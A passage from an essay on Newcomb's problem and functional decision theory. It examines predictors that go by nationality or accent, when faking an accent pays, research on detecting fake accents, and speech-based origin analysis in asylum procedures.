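Against a perfect simulator, her baseline is to take both boxes. Her search finds the simulation. If the simulation does whatever she does, taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so she takes one box.

The author explains the comparison in the third step with rock-paper-scissors. A simple program forecasts a player's next move from patterns in her recent ones. A follower of CDT may expect to win about as often as she loses. Once she accounts for the program's accuracy, she will see that she does much worse and may be better off refusing to play. The program contains no copy of her reasoning. Pragmatic FDT can therefore respond to some of the predictors that, according to MacAskill, FDT has to ignore.

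The requirement that a match be useful also addresses another of MacAskill's worries. He pointed out that part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the chooser's algorithm, and under FDT she would then imagine the economy changing along with her decision. The author replies that nobody has yet proposed a plausible match between a brain and the economy that the brain's owner could exploit.

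### From nationality to simulation

The author accepts that the advice changes as predictors become more sophisticated, and thinks it may change more than once. If the predictor reads nationality, the chooser can't find a useful match, because nothing in her decision function selects her nationality, so she takes both boxes. If the predictor runs a full simulation, the match is obvious and she takes one box. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she can go back to taking both boxes in reality. The advice changes when a useful match appears or changes, so people who differ in their ability to find matches may reasonably choose differently.

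A perceptive human with a good instinct for who will take one box falls between a predictor that uses nationality and one that uses simulation. The author says the chooser would like to convey that she will one-box if the human is sharp enough to see it, and two-box otherwise. This is hard to convey, except perhaps to someone who knows her well. Usually, then, she two-boxes, the human predicts it, and she leaves with $1,000.

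That advice is hard to accept with the usual prizes. Suppose the human is right 60% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. If he senses what the chooser has really decided, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. If he goes by her clothes or accent, which are the same whatever she decides, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She can't tell which he is doing from his accuracy, and even a slight ability to sense her decision would justify one-boxing. If she ignores the link until a match meets her standard of proof, she could give up a lot of money. MacAskill's jump also reappears at the point where a match becomes good enough to count.

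The author also acknowledges a weakness in the second step. The examples rely on human judgement to say which matches exist, so the results may come from that judgement rather than from the algorithm. The author replies that we are using judgement only to detect facts that a sufficiently capable reasoner would find anyway. This seems fair for a simulator, since we know from the problem's description that the simulation copies the chooser. It is less convincing for the perceptive human, because we don't know what he is responding to.

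### Scots who understand the predictor

The same essay claims that as Scots come to understand the nationality rule, they will start taking both boxes and still find the million. Even if Scots one-box because they follow something like FDT, and the predictor is rewarding them for following it, the author argues that they should take both boxes, because the reward depends on who they are and would be there whatever they chose.

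Whether a Scot can safely take both boxes depends on where the predictor's rule came from. Suppose the predictor watched earlier Scots one-box out of habit and learned to fill the box for Scots. A Scot who now thinks the problem through is reasoning differently from them, so her conclusion has no bearing on what they did, and she can safely take the extra $1,000. But if the earlier Scots followed FDT and knew everything she knows, they would have reached the same conclusion she does. If it were right to take both boxes, they would have done so, and the predictor would never have learned to fill the box for Scots.

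This is Demski's fairy tale with all Scots as readers. Nationality is fixed, but the statistic linking it to one-boxing came from people's choices, and it matters to a follower of FDT whether those people reasoned as she does. The author's claim is sound for Scots who *come to* understand the predictor, because the earlier Scots didn't understand it. It doesn't follow that people in a nation that had always understood the predictor could take both boxes and still expect them to be full.

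### Fair and unfair problems

Some defenders of FDT would say that the nationality rule is a poor test of a decision theory. MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as claiming that FDT appears to do better than its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They call such problems "fair". This restriction is meant to exclude cases such as a predictor giving a million dollars to anyone who follows CDT. MacAskill replies that they can't define the class of fair problems precisely, and that doing better on them would not settle much, since each theory has its own view of what maximising expected utility means.

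*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another forum essay from July 2026, defends the restriction with a symmetry argument. For every problem that rewards people for following CDT, there is a matching one that rewards them for following FDT. Unless we have a reason to give one problem in a pair more weight, the two cancel out, and only the fair problems can distinguish the theories. In the essay's standard problems, the predictor simulates the chooser perfectly but can't see which theory she follows, and the chooser knows in advance what kinds of simulation she might be in.

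A commenter objects that Newcomb's original problem is itself unfair under other reasonable definitions of fairness. The predictor punishes people for choosing the act with the best causal consequences, as followers of CDT do. The symmetry argument doesn't resolve this, because we have to decide what counts as rewarding an agent's behaviour rather than rewarding a theory before we can say which problems cancel out.

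The nationality rule makes the problem unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the outcome doesn't depend only on behaviour. A Scot and an English person who make the same choice leave with sums $1,000,000 apart. A problem in which the predictor goes by how you acted years ago is also unfair. The claim that FDT succeeds on fair problems is therefore no evidence that it gives good advice in these cases, and failure in them wouldn't refute the claim. If MacAskill is right that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their reasoning, the claim may cover few of the predictions people face.

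In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take her to town only if he thinks she will pay him once they arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT does better in this problem than both CDT and EDT. But a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that an FDT agent wouldn't pay a human driver, because he goes by facial expressions and isn't running the hitchhiker's algorithm. Another commenter replies that one human may be a fairly good model of another. FDT has no settled answer to how good the driver's model of the hitchhiker must be, even though this is one of the theory's best-known examples.

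Demski offers a way to compare theories without first deciding which problems are fair. He favours updateless decision theory (UDT), a relative of FDT in which an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff, calculated before she learns anything about her situation. For the nationality rule, we can imagine that chance first makes a person Scottish or English, then the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and finally she chooses. Her policy has no effect on her nationality, so always taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than always taking one. With a simulator that is right 90% of the time, the forecast depends on her policy, and always taking one box is worth $799,000 more.

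On this measure, the best policy differs between two predictors with the same record, and the order of events explains why. This measure is an improvement on an undefined notion of fairness. But we had to specify whether the forecast responds to the policy before we could calculate anything, and that is still difficult to determine for the perceptive human or the hitchhiker's driver.

### What makes one-boxing attractive

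Before the essay appeared, Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing when the predictor uses nationality. MacAskill answered that FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method.

The readers who wrote to *Scientific American* support him to some extent, since many of the one-boxers worked out their cutoff from the predictor's accuracy alone. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by MIRI, the research institute where FDT was developed, a correspondent took a more modest view of the theory, suggesting that it may be best understood as a way of formalising problems that contain high-performance predictors. On that view, it is no surprise that FDT has nothing special to offer when the predictor only knows where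 you were born.

Most commenters who heard about the nationality rule found two-boxing obvious, but they were imagining someone who knows her nationality, so their reaction may not show that the method of prediction matters to people's intuitions. The foundling, who doesn't know hers, is a better test because she separates two kinds of one-boxer. Those who are persuaded by the averages will want her to take one box from either predictor, and they should prefer EDT to FDT. Those who one-box because a good predictor has in effect already seen them decide can agree that she should take both boxes when the predictor has seen only her passport.

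MacAskill's objection therefore shows that we can't count everyone who finds one-boxing attractive as a supporter of FDT. FDT's advice to the foundling may still be good, though, since she can't become Scottish by taking one box.

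## What faking the accent changes

Taking one box can't make an English woman Scottish, but she may be able to fake a Scottish accent before the predictor makes its forecast. A footnote in the 2026 essay on pragmatic FDT considers whether the English could make a fortune this way, and answers that they could do so only if the predictor is dim enough to be fooled. In that case, according to the essay, "the accent has become the predictive variable", standing in for a nationality that the predictor can no longer reliably read.

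A fake accent can't help unless the predictor responds to accents, as the author says. Imitation usually doesn't change what the forecast depends on, although the word "become" suggests that it does.

### What the accent is connected to

MacAskill's example doesn't say why Scots tend to one-box. Suppose it has something to do with upbringing, meaning where a person was born and who raised her. Upbringing then has several effects:

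- upbringing → nationality → birth record
- upbringing → accent
- upbringing → habits of thought → choice of boxes

A Scottish birth record, a Scottish accent and a tendency to one-box have a common cause, and none of them affects the others. If the English woman's parents had been Scots who raised her in Glasgow, she would probably have all three. This makes them correlated in the population, so a predictor can use either the record or the accent to forecast the choice. But if she learns the accent from a coach at thirty, her record and her habits of thought stay the same.

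We can find out what a forecast depends on by changing one link at a time. Here we compare a predictor that checks birth records with one that only hears people speak.

| The only change | Forecast from birth records | Forecast from speech |
|---|---|---|
| An English woman learns a convincing Scottish accent | Still two-boxing | Switches to one-boxing |
| A clerk registers an English woman as Scottish by mistake | Switches to one-boxing | Still two-boxing |
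| An English woman decides to take one box | Still two-boxing | Still two-boxing |
| A woman with an English record and accent is really Scottish | Still two-boxing | Still two-boxing |

The last row shows that neither predictor reads nationality itself. A forged birth certificate would fool the one that checks records, just as a fake accent fools the one that uses accent. The footnote's contrast between reading nationality and reading accent is therefore a contrast between two stand-ins, records and accent, and records are probably harder to fake.

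As long as every Scot has a Scottish birth record and a Scottish accent, and every English person has English ones, the two predictors make the same forecasts about all 2,000 people, so we couldn't have drawn up this table by watching them work. To tell them apart, we could coach a random half of a group of English volunteers in a Scottish accent and see whether the predictor fills more of their boxes. If the volunteers chose whether to be coached, those with Scottish parents might be keener, and their birth records might differ too.

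The essay on pragmatic FDT recommends randomised trials for a similar reason, to check whether a predictor with an impressive record is tracking how people decide or relying on a superficial correlation, such as the one with a gene.

### A predictor that weighs both

A predictor could also combine records and speech. Suppose it starts with equal odds that a person is Scottish or English. It also uses the facts that 95% of Scots and 2% of English people sound Scottish, and that 1% of birth records give the wrong nationality. Errors in the records are independent of how people speak.

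A woman with an English birth record now comes in and sounds Scottish. The predictor compares two explanations:

- She is a Scot with a faulty record: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- She is English and sounds Scottish: 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198

Given her accent, the probability that she is Scottish is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or about 32%, compared with about 0.05% if she had sounded English. The predictor still estimates that she is more likely to be English, so it leaves the box empty.

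If 5% of the records were wrong, the same accent would raise the probability to 71%, and she would get the million. The outcome changes when about 1 record in 48 is wrong. For a person with no record, the accent alone would decide the prediction.

Whether the accent is a predictive variable therefore depends on what else the predictor knows about the person. If the predictor has accurate records, an English woman can't change her forecast by changing her voice, even though the predictor listens carefully to it. Before paying for lessons, she needs to know whether her accent could change the forecast, not just whether the predictor considers accents.

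The balance matters less if the predictor doesn't make an all-or-nothing forecast. Hoang's predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the chance that the person will one-box. With the figures above and 1% of records wrong, the Scottish accent would raise that chance from about 10% to 36%. The accent would then be worth about $259,000 on average, even though the predictor would still rate the woman as probably English.

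### Whether the accent "became" the predictive variable

The predictor that only hears speech was using accent as its predictive variable before anyone thought of faking it. It would have forecast two-boxing for a Scot who had lost her accent after years in Surrey, and left her box empty. But as long as accent and nationality agreed in everyone it met, people could say that it went by nationality and no case would contradict them. The first successful imitator shows that this description was wrong and that the forecast depended on accent all along.

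The first person to fake the accent and two-box makes the accent slightly less informative. Before she arrives, 900 of the 1,000 people with Scottish accents one-box, or 90%. Afterward, the share is 900 of 1,001, or 89.9%. Many imitators would weaken the link much more, and the predictor might then adopt a different rule, but the first imitator still faces the existing one.

On another reading of the footnote, "become" is accurate. The footnote describes a predictor that can *no longer* reliably read nationality, which suggests that it once could. Perhaps it used to check birth records, lost access to them, and began listening to people instead. Accent would then have become the predictive variable only because the predictor changed its method, a change the imitator exploits but did not cause.

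"Dim" is also a little unfair to the predictor. Even a brilliant predictor may be unable to find out where a caller was born if it has only a telephone line. It may not consider nationality at all. Suppose it has only a stack of voice recordings, each labelled with the number of boxes the speaker took, and it notices that people with a certain accent usually take one. Someone who imitated that accent would get her million without deceiving the predictor about her nationality.

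### Why faking is unlike choosing a box

The English woman learns the accent before the predictor hears her and either fills the box or leaves it empty. She then chooses which boxes to take. Her accent can therefore cause the million to be there, but her choice is too late to affect it.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, considers this kind of timing very important. He divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor obtains its information. In the first stage, a person can still influence whether the predictor puts in the million, and Burgess advises her to do so by committing to one-boxing. In the second, he says, the evidence supports taking both boxes.

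This is good advice if the predictor can detect a commitment, but a predictor that only hears an accent can't. If an English woman sincerely commits herself to one-boxing, tells nobody, and speaks in her usual voice, she will get an empty box. Burgess doesn't recommend trying to trick the predictor, but an imitator can still use his division to work out when she has to act. What she should do then depends on the predictive variable. Here it is her accent, so changing her intentions wouldn't help.

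CDT, EDT and FDT often disagree about which boxes to take, but they can all recommend faking the accent. Suppose an English woman who fakes it has a chance s of passing as Scottish. If she knows that she is English and that the predictor goes by speech, the probability of a full box under each theory is s if she fakes the accent and zero if she speaks normally. CDT and FDT both count the effect of her accent on the box directly. EDT counts it because an act that tends to cause a full box is also evidence of one. A follower of pragmatic FDT reaches the same conclusion without having to find a process that matches her own reasoning.

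CDT's followers ignore the forecast when they choose boxes, yet CDT recommends going to such trouble over it. The dialogue *newcomb university* helps explain why. It is set in a building whose electrical outlets contain brain scanners and run one of two programs. Under one program, touching the outlet gives you a shock, but not touching it gives you a worse one. Under the other, touching it plays a beautiful melody. The outlet selects its program before you decide, so touching is better either way. A character called Causey touches an outlet, gets a shock, and admits to never having heard the melody. Neutra walks past and nothing happens.

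Suppose Causey could buy a helmet that made the scanners mistake Causey's brain for Neutra's. Under CDT, Causey should put it on before going near an outlet, then touch the outlet to hear the melody. Causey accepts the shocks only because it is too late to influence the program. The helmet serves the same purpose as faking a Scottish accent, and a follower of CDT has no reason to refuse either.

### When faking pays

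Let c be the cost of faking the accent, and assume that a failed attempt carries no penalty. An English woman who doesn't fake it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If she does, and then takes both boxes, her expected payoff is

s × $1,001,000 + (1 − s) × $1,000 − c

which simplifies to $1,000 + s × $1,000,000 − c. The $1,000 in the clear box is hers in either case, so it drops out of the comparison. Faking the accent pays when

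s × $1,000,000 > c

If coaching costs $1,000, it pays when she has more than a 0.1% chance of passing. At 2%, the attempt is worth $20,000 on average, or $19,000 after the cost of coaching. At 50%, she could spend almost half a million dollars on lessons and still expect to gain.

A penalty for failure would raise the threshold, and someone who can't afford to lose $1,000 might reasonably decline a 0.2% chance of a million. But the prize is so large compared with the cost of coaching that trying makes sense for most people, even if they are bad at accents.

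Since s is the chance that her fake accent gets the box filled, it has to include any doubt about how the predictor works. Suppose she thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor goes by speech, and that she would pass 20% of the time if it did. Then s is 0.2%, and $1,000 of coaching has an expected return of $2,000. According to the footnote, faking works *only if* the accent fools the predictor. This is a condition for success, and she can have good reason to try without believing that she will probably meet it.

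If the predictor already mistakes some English people for Scots, s should be the increase in her chance of a full box. Suppose it classifies 5% of ordinary English speakers as Scottish. Coaching that raises her chance from 5% to 5.05% adds only $500 to her expected winnings, so it isn't worth $1,000. Coaching that raises her chance to 6% adds $10,000.

Accent coaching doesn't help a woman fool a predictor that checks accurate birth records, because the forecast doesn't depend on how she speaks. It doesn't help against a perfect simulator either, because the simulation would include her putting on the accent and then taking both boxes. The predictor would therefore leave the box empty even if she sounded Scottish.

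### What the successful imitator should do next

If the English woman passes as Scottish, she should then take both boxes. If she knows that she passed, she can have $1,000,000 by taking one box or $1,001,000 by taking both. If she doesn't know, the probability of a full box is s whichever she chooses, because the predictor based its forecast only on her accent. The accent it heard screens off her choice from the forecast, just as nationality did in the original example.

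In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill defends a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which covers the case where she knows. Under this principle, a person who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He argues that FDT violates it in a case he calls Bomb. A predictor simulated you and concluded that you would pay $100 to take the right-hand box, so she put a bomb in the left-hand box and wrote you a note saying so. Her simulations go wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. FDT still recommends taking the left-hand box, because if your algorithm had produced that choice, the simulation would almost certainly have produced it too, and there would be no bomb.

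The imitator's case is different because the predictor heard her voice and ran no simulation of her. If her algorithm had produced a different choice of boxes, the predictor would still have heard a Scottish accent. FDT therefore agrees with Guaranteed Payoffs here, and its followers can take the extra $1,000 along with everyone else.

The English woman can plan to take both boxes from her first lesson with the coach without spoiling the disguise, because the predictor will hear only how she pronounces her words. Her intentions would matter if the predictor were examining her character. Mackie's *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977) considers what character would be best to have if a predictor who reads people's psychology could be fooled. The player should look like someone who takes only the closed box, and should perhaps even begin by intending to do so, before changing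 his mind at the last minute and taking both. This self-deception may be very hard, since he has to form an intention he also hopes to abandon.

A commenter on the forum essay *FDT only applies to embedded agents* observes that you can beat a bad predictor by looking as if you will one-box and then two-boxing, but says there is no good formalism for this. Ordinary expected utility is enough for the accent, though, because speaking and choosing are separate acts and the predictor responds only to the first. We can therefore work out the best way to do each in turn.

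The commenter's pessimism makes more sense if the predictor can detect that you are trying to outwit it. The commenter says that if you two-box because you think a predictor is bad, you become predictable and the predictor gets better. A predictor that could tell which Scottish accents were coached might infer that those speakers had understood its rule and planned to take both boxes, which would give it a strong reason to forecast two-boxing. But it would then no longer respond only to whether a person sounds Scottish, and the imitator would have to redo the calculation with a new value for s.

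### Misreading nationality and misforecasting the choice

An imitator can mislead the predictor about her nationality without misleading it about which boxes she will choose. Suppose again that the predictor infers nationality from accent and fills the box for anyone it takes to be Scottish. It is using nationality as a proxy for the choice of boxes, and it can be right or wrong about each.

| | Forecast of the choice is right | Forecast of the choice is wrong |
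|---|---|---|
| **Right about nationality** | A Scot one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. An English person two-boxes and gets $1,000. | A Scot two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. An English person one-boxes and gets nothing. |
| **Wrong about nationality** | An English imitator one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. A Scot who sounds English two-boxes and gets $1,000. | An English imitator two-boxes and gets $1,001,000. A Scot who sounds English one-boxes and gets nothing. |

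The payoffs in the two rows are identical, so once the predictor has classified someone, her real nationality makes no difference to what she can win.

Surprisingly, the predictor is right about an English imitator who one-boxes. It mistakes her for a Scot and so predicts that she will one-box. The prediction is correct only because she is an exception to the rule that English people two-box. If she had spoken in her own accent, the predictor would have identified her as English and wrongly predicted that she would two-box.

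So some imitators would improve the predictor's accuracy. Without any imitation, it correctly forecasts 1,800 of the 2,000 choices, or 90%. Suppose the 100 English people who one-box all learn to pass as Scots and still one-box. The predictor is now wrong about the nationality of 100 people, but it forecasts 1,900 choices correctly, or 95%. Accent is now a better guide to the choice than nationality, because 1,000 of the 1,100 people who sound Scottish take one box and none of the 900 who sound English do.

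If 100 of the English two-boxers learn the accent instead, and go on two-boxing, the predictor makes the same number of mistakes about nationality but forecasts only 1,700 choices correctly, or 85%. The harm imitation does to a forecast therefore depends on what the imitators choose as well as how many there are.

An imitator who understands the rule will take both boxes, so she will normally make the forecast less accurate. If an English woman fakes the accent and then takes only one box, she misleads the predictor about her birthplace but still does what it predicted, and she gives up $1,000.

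## How well people fake accents and how well listeners notice

Coaching that costs $1,000 is worth the money if it gives an English woman more than a 0.1% chance, s, of passing as Scottish. Experiments on imitated accents suggest that even untrained people pass far more often than that when the listener hears only one sentence.

### Accents as honest signals

Evolutionary researchers study fake accents because of a puzzle about cooperation. If people help anyone who sounds like a member of their group, an outsider who copies the accent can collect help and give none in return. Biologists call a signal *honest* if it is hard to fake, and the preprint *Accents as honest signals of in-group membership* (2021) applies this idea to speech. It proposes that as groups grew and impostors became a greater danger, signals of membership became more complex and members became better at spotting false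 ones.

In *Affiliative terms as a linguistic tool for improving perceptions of out-group members*, Grueter et al. (2021) found that people trust speakers of their own dialect more. Friendly terms of address didn't seem to bring a similar benefit, probably because anyone can easily copy them.

Listeners' skill at detecting imitation may matter more than outsiders' skill at imitating. *Shibboleth* (Goodman, Caines and Foley, 2023) simulated the contest between insiders and outsiders over many generations, and the insiders' ability to detect imitators had the greater effect on the outcome.

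### Testing seven accents

Goodman, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents*, measured how well people in Britain and Ireland detect fake accents. They used the accents of Belfast, Bristol, Dublin, Essex, Glasgow and north-east England, along with received pronunciation (RP), the standard British accent. Sixty-one volunteers, each a natural speaker of one of these accents, recorded sentences that bring out the differences between them, such as "Kit strutted across the room".

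The researchers then asked the volunteers to copy recordings of the six accents that were not their own. Volunteers copied speakers of their own sex and had two tries at each sentence. For each accent, the researchers kept the six imitations that they thought best reproduced its characteristic sounds.

In the first listening test, 55 volunteers each heard six genuine speakers of their own accent and six imitators, and said which were fake. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 934 people from the UK and Ireland then took part online. Those who spoke one of the seven accents did the same test, while the others heard one genuine and one fake recording of each accent. The online group was right 62% of the time.

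The table combines both rounds. Each range has a 95% probability of containing the true chance of a correct answer, by Goodman and colleagues' estimate.

| Accent | Listeners who speak it | Other listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Belfast | 68–83% | 59–76% |
| Glasgow | 66–85% | 48–71% |
| North-east England | 66–84% | 52–73% |
| Dublin | 62–80% | 46–68% |
| Bristol | 50–75% | 48–70% |
| RP | 51–67% | 42–64% |
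| Essex | 50–70% | 52–73% |

Every group did better than chance with its own accent, though Bristol, Essex and RP speakers may have done so only barely. Speakers from Glasgow, Dublin and north-east England were clearly better than other listeners at judging their own accents. Belfast speakers also did very well with theirs, but outsiders were fairly good at spotting a fake Belfast accent.

Goodman and colleagues suggest that these differences come from a history of conflict. Where people had long-standing tensions with outsiders, especially those from south-east England, they had reason to stress their accents and listen for impostors. They compare this with India near the end of British rule, when homespun caps and fur hats, which had once shown only what a person could afford, became signs of being Hindu or Muslim. Essex had less time to develop such a boundary between groups, since speakers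 of its accent moved there from London over the past 25 years.

The experiment did not directly test conflict as an explanation. The researchers checked whether a region's ethnic diversity predicted its listeners' success, but the results were inconclusive. Each group also judged different recordings, so Glaswegians might have done well because people are bad at imitating their accent. However, outsiders found the Glasgow fakes about as hard to spot as most of the others, which is evidence against that. Glaswegians' familiarity with the accent could also explain their success, though RP speakers presumably hear plenty of RP and had no clear advantage. Conflict remains a possible explanation, but seven accents are too few to establish it.

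Goodman and Foley (2025), in a follow-up with the same title, repeated the test through newspaper websites. Most of the 2,033 participants were in the United States. People who spoke none of the seven accents had a 50–57% chance of a correct answer, hardly better than guessing, while the 34 Glaswegians had a 71–81% chance. An English woman faking a Scottish accent would therefore probably have a better chance of fooling a predictor from outside Glasgow.

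### From a detection rate to s

If Glaswegians are right 75% of the time, it's tempting to conclude that an imitator has a 25% chance of fooling one. But a correct answer can mean either catching a fake or accepting a genuine speaker, and these detection rates combine the two. Let A be the overall accuracy and h the share of genuine speakers whom listeners accept. The share of fakes they catch is 1 − s. Half of the recordings were fakes, so

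A = ½ × h + ½ × (1 − s)

which rearranges to

s = 1 + h − 2A

When listeners are 75% accurate, s is 25% only if they make both kinds of mistake equally often. If they accept 90% of genuine speakers, they catch only 60% of fakes, and s is 40%. If they accept every genuine speaker, s is 50%. If they reject half of the genuine speakers, they must catch every fake, so s is zero.

Listeners can trade one kind of mistake for the other by becoming more or less suspicious. Psychologists therefore measure the ability to tell two things apart separately from the willingness to say yes. Their measure, written here for accents, is

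d′ = z(h) − z(s)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A listener who is right about 75% of genuine speakers and 75% of fakes has a d′ of about 1.35. If he relaxes until he accepts 95% of genuine speakers, with the same ability, s rises to about 62%. If he becomes so wary that he accepts only half of them, s falls to about 9%.

The people in the experiment were listening for fakes. A predictor that has never encountered an imitator has less reason to check for one, so an imitator's chance of fooling it may be nearer the higher figure.

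These figures are averages over many imitators. If 40% of fakes pass, each imitator might pass 40% of the time, or four in ten might always pass while the rest never do. An English woman could estimate s, her own chance of passing, by recording herself, mixing the clips with real Scottish voices, and asking a few dozen Glaswegians to pick out the fakes. Her estimate would be the proportion who accepted her voice as real, at least for listeners who are as alert to fakes as these.

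### Longer speech and better imitators

The recordings lasted only two or three seconds (University of Cambridge, 2024). The researchers expect listeners to do better with longer clips or in face-to-face conversation.

Suppose a predictor accepts 90% of sentences spoken by real Scots and 40% of those spoken by imitators, and fills the box only if every sentence sounds right. If its judgements were independent, an imitator would pass a two-sentence test 16% of the time and an eight-sentence test only 0.07% of the time, which is too low to justify $1,000 of coaching. But only 43% of real Scots would pass the eight-sentence test. In practice, the imitator's chance would fall more slowly with each added sentence, because someone who gets the vowels right in one sentence will probably get them right in the next.

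The volunteers were also amateurs who stood to gain only a chance of a gift card. Someone with a million dollars at stake could hire a coach and practise for months. But the volunteers had a recording to copy and a script to read, and the researchers discarded their less convincing attempts. A coached imitator might have to answer questions she had not rehearsed. We therefore can't tell from the study whether she would be more or less likely than they were to fool listeners.

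Other phonetic studies suggest that some people imitate accents very well. *A Switch of Dialect as Disguise* (Sjöström, Eriksson and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment in which Markham asked Swedes to read aloud in Swedish dialects other than their own. Some of them could hide their identity this way. Markham pointed out that a disguise must also sound natural to avoid suspicion.

Sjöström and colleagues avoided the problem of imperfect imitation by using a man who spoke two dialects natively. He was born near Stockholm, moved to Scania in southern Sweden at five, and used both dialects daily. Eighty listeners heard him read *The Princess and the Pea*, then tried to recognise his voice among clips from five speakers. When his clips were in the same dialect as the reading, the listeners' sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9, equivalent to being right 83% of the time if they were equally likely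 to miss his voice and to mistake another voice for his. When his clips were in the other dialect, they did no better than guessing.

The listeners were judging who was speaking, so this isn't an error rate for fake accents. But it suggests that listeners can rely so heavily on accent that they miss everything else about a voice.

Imitators may sound more typical of a place than its own people. In *Imitated or authentic*, Neuhauser and Simpson (2007) played real and imitated foreign accents to German listeners, who were better at naming the imitated ones. Neuhauser and Simpson think this was probably because the imitators used stereotypical features. The listeners were less good at judging which accents were authentic. A predictor that only identifies accents might therefore classify an exaggerated fake as Scottish more readily than it would a real Scot's mild accent.

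### Language analysis in asylum cases

Governments use speech as a proxy for origin when asylum applicants have no documents to show where they come from, a practice called language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO). In *Duly verified* (2018), the linguist Yaron Matras reports that the UK Home Office commissioned 4,760 analyses from two Swedish firms, Verified and Sprakab, between 2014 and 2017, at about £250 each.

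At the firm Verified, an applicant speaks over the telephone for about half an hour. The Institute of Race Relations, a British think tank, explains in *Failed by Words* that the firm follows professional guidelines under which linguists supervise trained native speakers. The analysts check whether the applicant's speech fits the place she says she comes from. If they decide it does not, they test another place that seems more likely.

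Hoskin (2022) writes in *Shifting the Burden* that little research has measured how often such judgements are right. In his own experiments, Syrians were significantly better than other Arabic speakers at identifying Syrian speakers. Goodman and colleagues give figures from related work by Hoskin and Foulkes, then unpublished. Syrian listeners, linguists or not, had recognition rates of about 90–100%. Non-Syrian linguists, and Arabic speakers from elsewhere with no training in linguistics, rejected about 85–88% of the speakers they should have rejected.

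The correct rejection rate is more useful to an imitator than overall accuracy because it directly gives her chance of passing, which here would be 12–15%. A skilled imitator could have a better chance, since recognising that someone speaks a different dialect may be easier than catching someone who is imitating yours.

Linguists disagree about who should do the listening. In *The role of 'educated native speakers' in providing language analysis*, Fraser (2009) examines how to divide responsibility between native speakers and qualified linguists. The Institute of Race Relations objects in *Language testing of asylum claimants* that many Sprakab analysts assess languages other than their first. The experiments support this objection, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that asylum tests should use native speakers. But their RP results show that being a native speaker doesn't always help much.

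After a UK Supreme Court judgment, the Home Office issued new instructions to officials in August 2014, emphasising that an asylum decision "must not rely solely on the language analysis".

### Dialect-recognition software

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) introduced software for this purpose in 2017. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links this to the arrival of large numbers of asylum seekers and to the scandal of Franco A., a German far-right extremist who obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

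BAMF's instructions to staff, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, allow them to ask for a speech sample by telephone if an applicant has no valid passport, or if they doubt her documents or her account of her origin. BAMF's software compares the sample with a database of recorded speech, assigns it to a language or regional dialect, and produces a report. By October 2017 BAMF had announced 1,200 usable analyses, according to a paper of the Bundestag, the German parliament.

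Officials told DW (*Refugee agency unveils ID technology*, 2017) that the software only assists decision-makers by showing them when to question someone more thoroughly. But applicants may find its results hard to dispute. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, reports that information about such systems has become increasingly hard to obtain. In a 2022 information request, Ozkul asked BAMF for its evaluation results, the current error rate, and whether applicants could object to an incorrect result.

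BAMF has extended its dialect recognition software to Farsi, Dari and Pashto. AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software* reports that Mark Liberman, a computational linguist who directs the consortium that supplies most of the software's training data, is sceptical about training a machine to classify them.

A single error rate would not show how well the software handles imitation, because identifying the dialect that speech most resembles is a different task from detecting whether the speaker is faking that dialect. Even if the software almost never misclassified people speaking naturally, it would presumably classify a good enough imitation of Syrian Arabic as Syrian.

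### When honest people sound wrong

An applicant may also sound wrong without imitating anyone. Matras reviewed 50 of Verified's reports on Syrians whose claims the Home Office had rejected and whose lawyers had asked for a second opinion. One 17-year-old's speech had some Egyptian features. He said he had left Syria at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and later shared a flat with an Egyptian. Matras considered the mixture consistent with this history. In *LADO a conflict of paradigms* (2023), he again stresses that analysts need to consider that people move and may speak several languages.

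Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes (2020), in *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, reply that consistency is not enough and that an analyst must compare how likely the speech is if the applicant's story is true with how likely it is if the story is false. Suppose 70% of Syrians with the teenager's history would pick up Egyptian features, and 90% of Egyptians posing as Syrians would show some. Those features would then be only weak evidence against him. If just 10% of such Syrians would pick them up, the same features would be strong evidence. Hoskin and colleagues criticise both Verified and Matras for not making this comparison from the start.

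They also see a danger in relying on the applicant's own story. An Egyptian who can't get rid of his Egyptian vowels could invent an Egyptian flatmate. His accent would then not need to be as convincing, because the analyst would already have an innocent explanation for his mistakes.

People raised across a border can mislead listeners without faking an accent. A Scot who grew up a few miles inside England may have a genuine English accent. A listener would be right to conclude that she grew up in England, but wrong to conclude that she isn't Scottish. Similarly, a Syrian citizen who grew up in Lebanon may naturally sound Lebanese.

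Mistakes of this kind can be common even when analysts are good at their job. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants who say they are Syrian are telling the truth, and that analysts correctly judge 90% of the genuine Syrians and 90% of the impostors. They will reject 90 impostors and 90 genuine Syrians. Training analysts to recognize fake accents would help them catch some of the remaining 10 impostors, but it wouldn't help a Syrian whose real accent comes from somewhere else.

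## Predictors that read dispositions

An English woman can change her accent without changing her plans, because the two are linked only through her upbringing. Other predictors look for signs of the decision itself. A lender or an employer may try to judge from a stranger's face and manner whether she will keep her word. To mislead them, she has to look like someone who will keep her word when she doesn't intend to, which may be much harder than imitating an accent.

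### Parfit's hitchhiker

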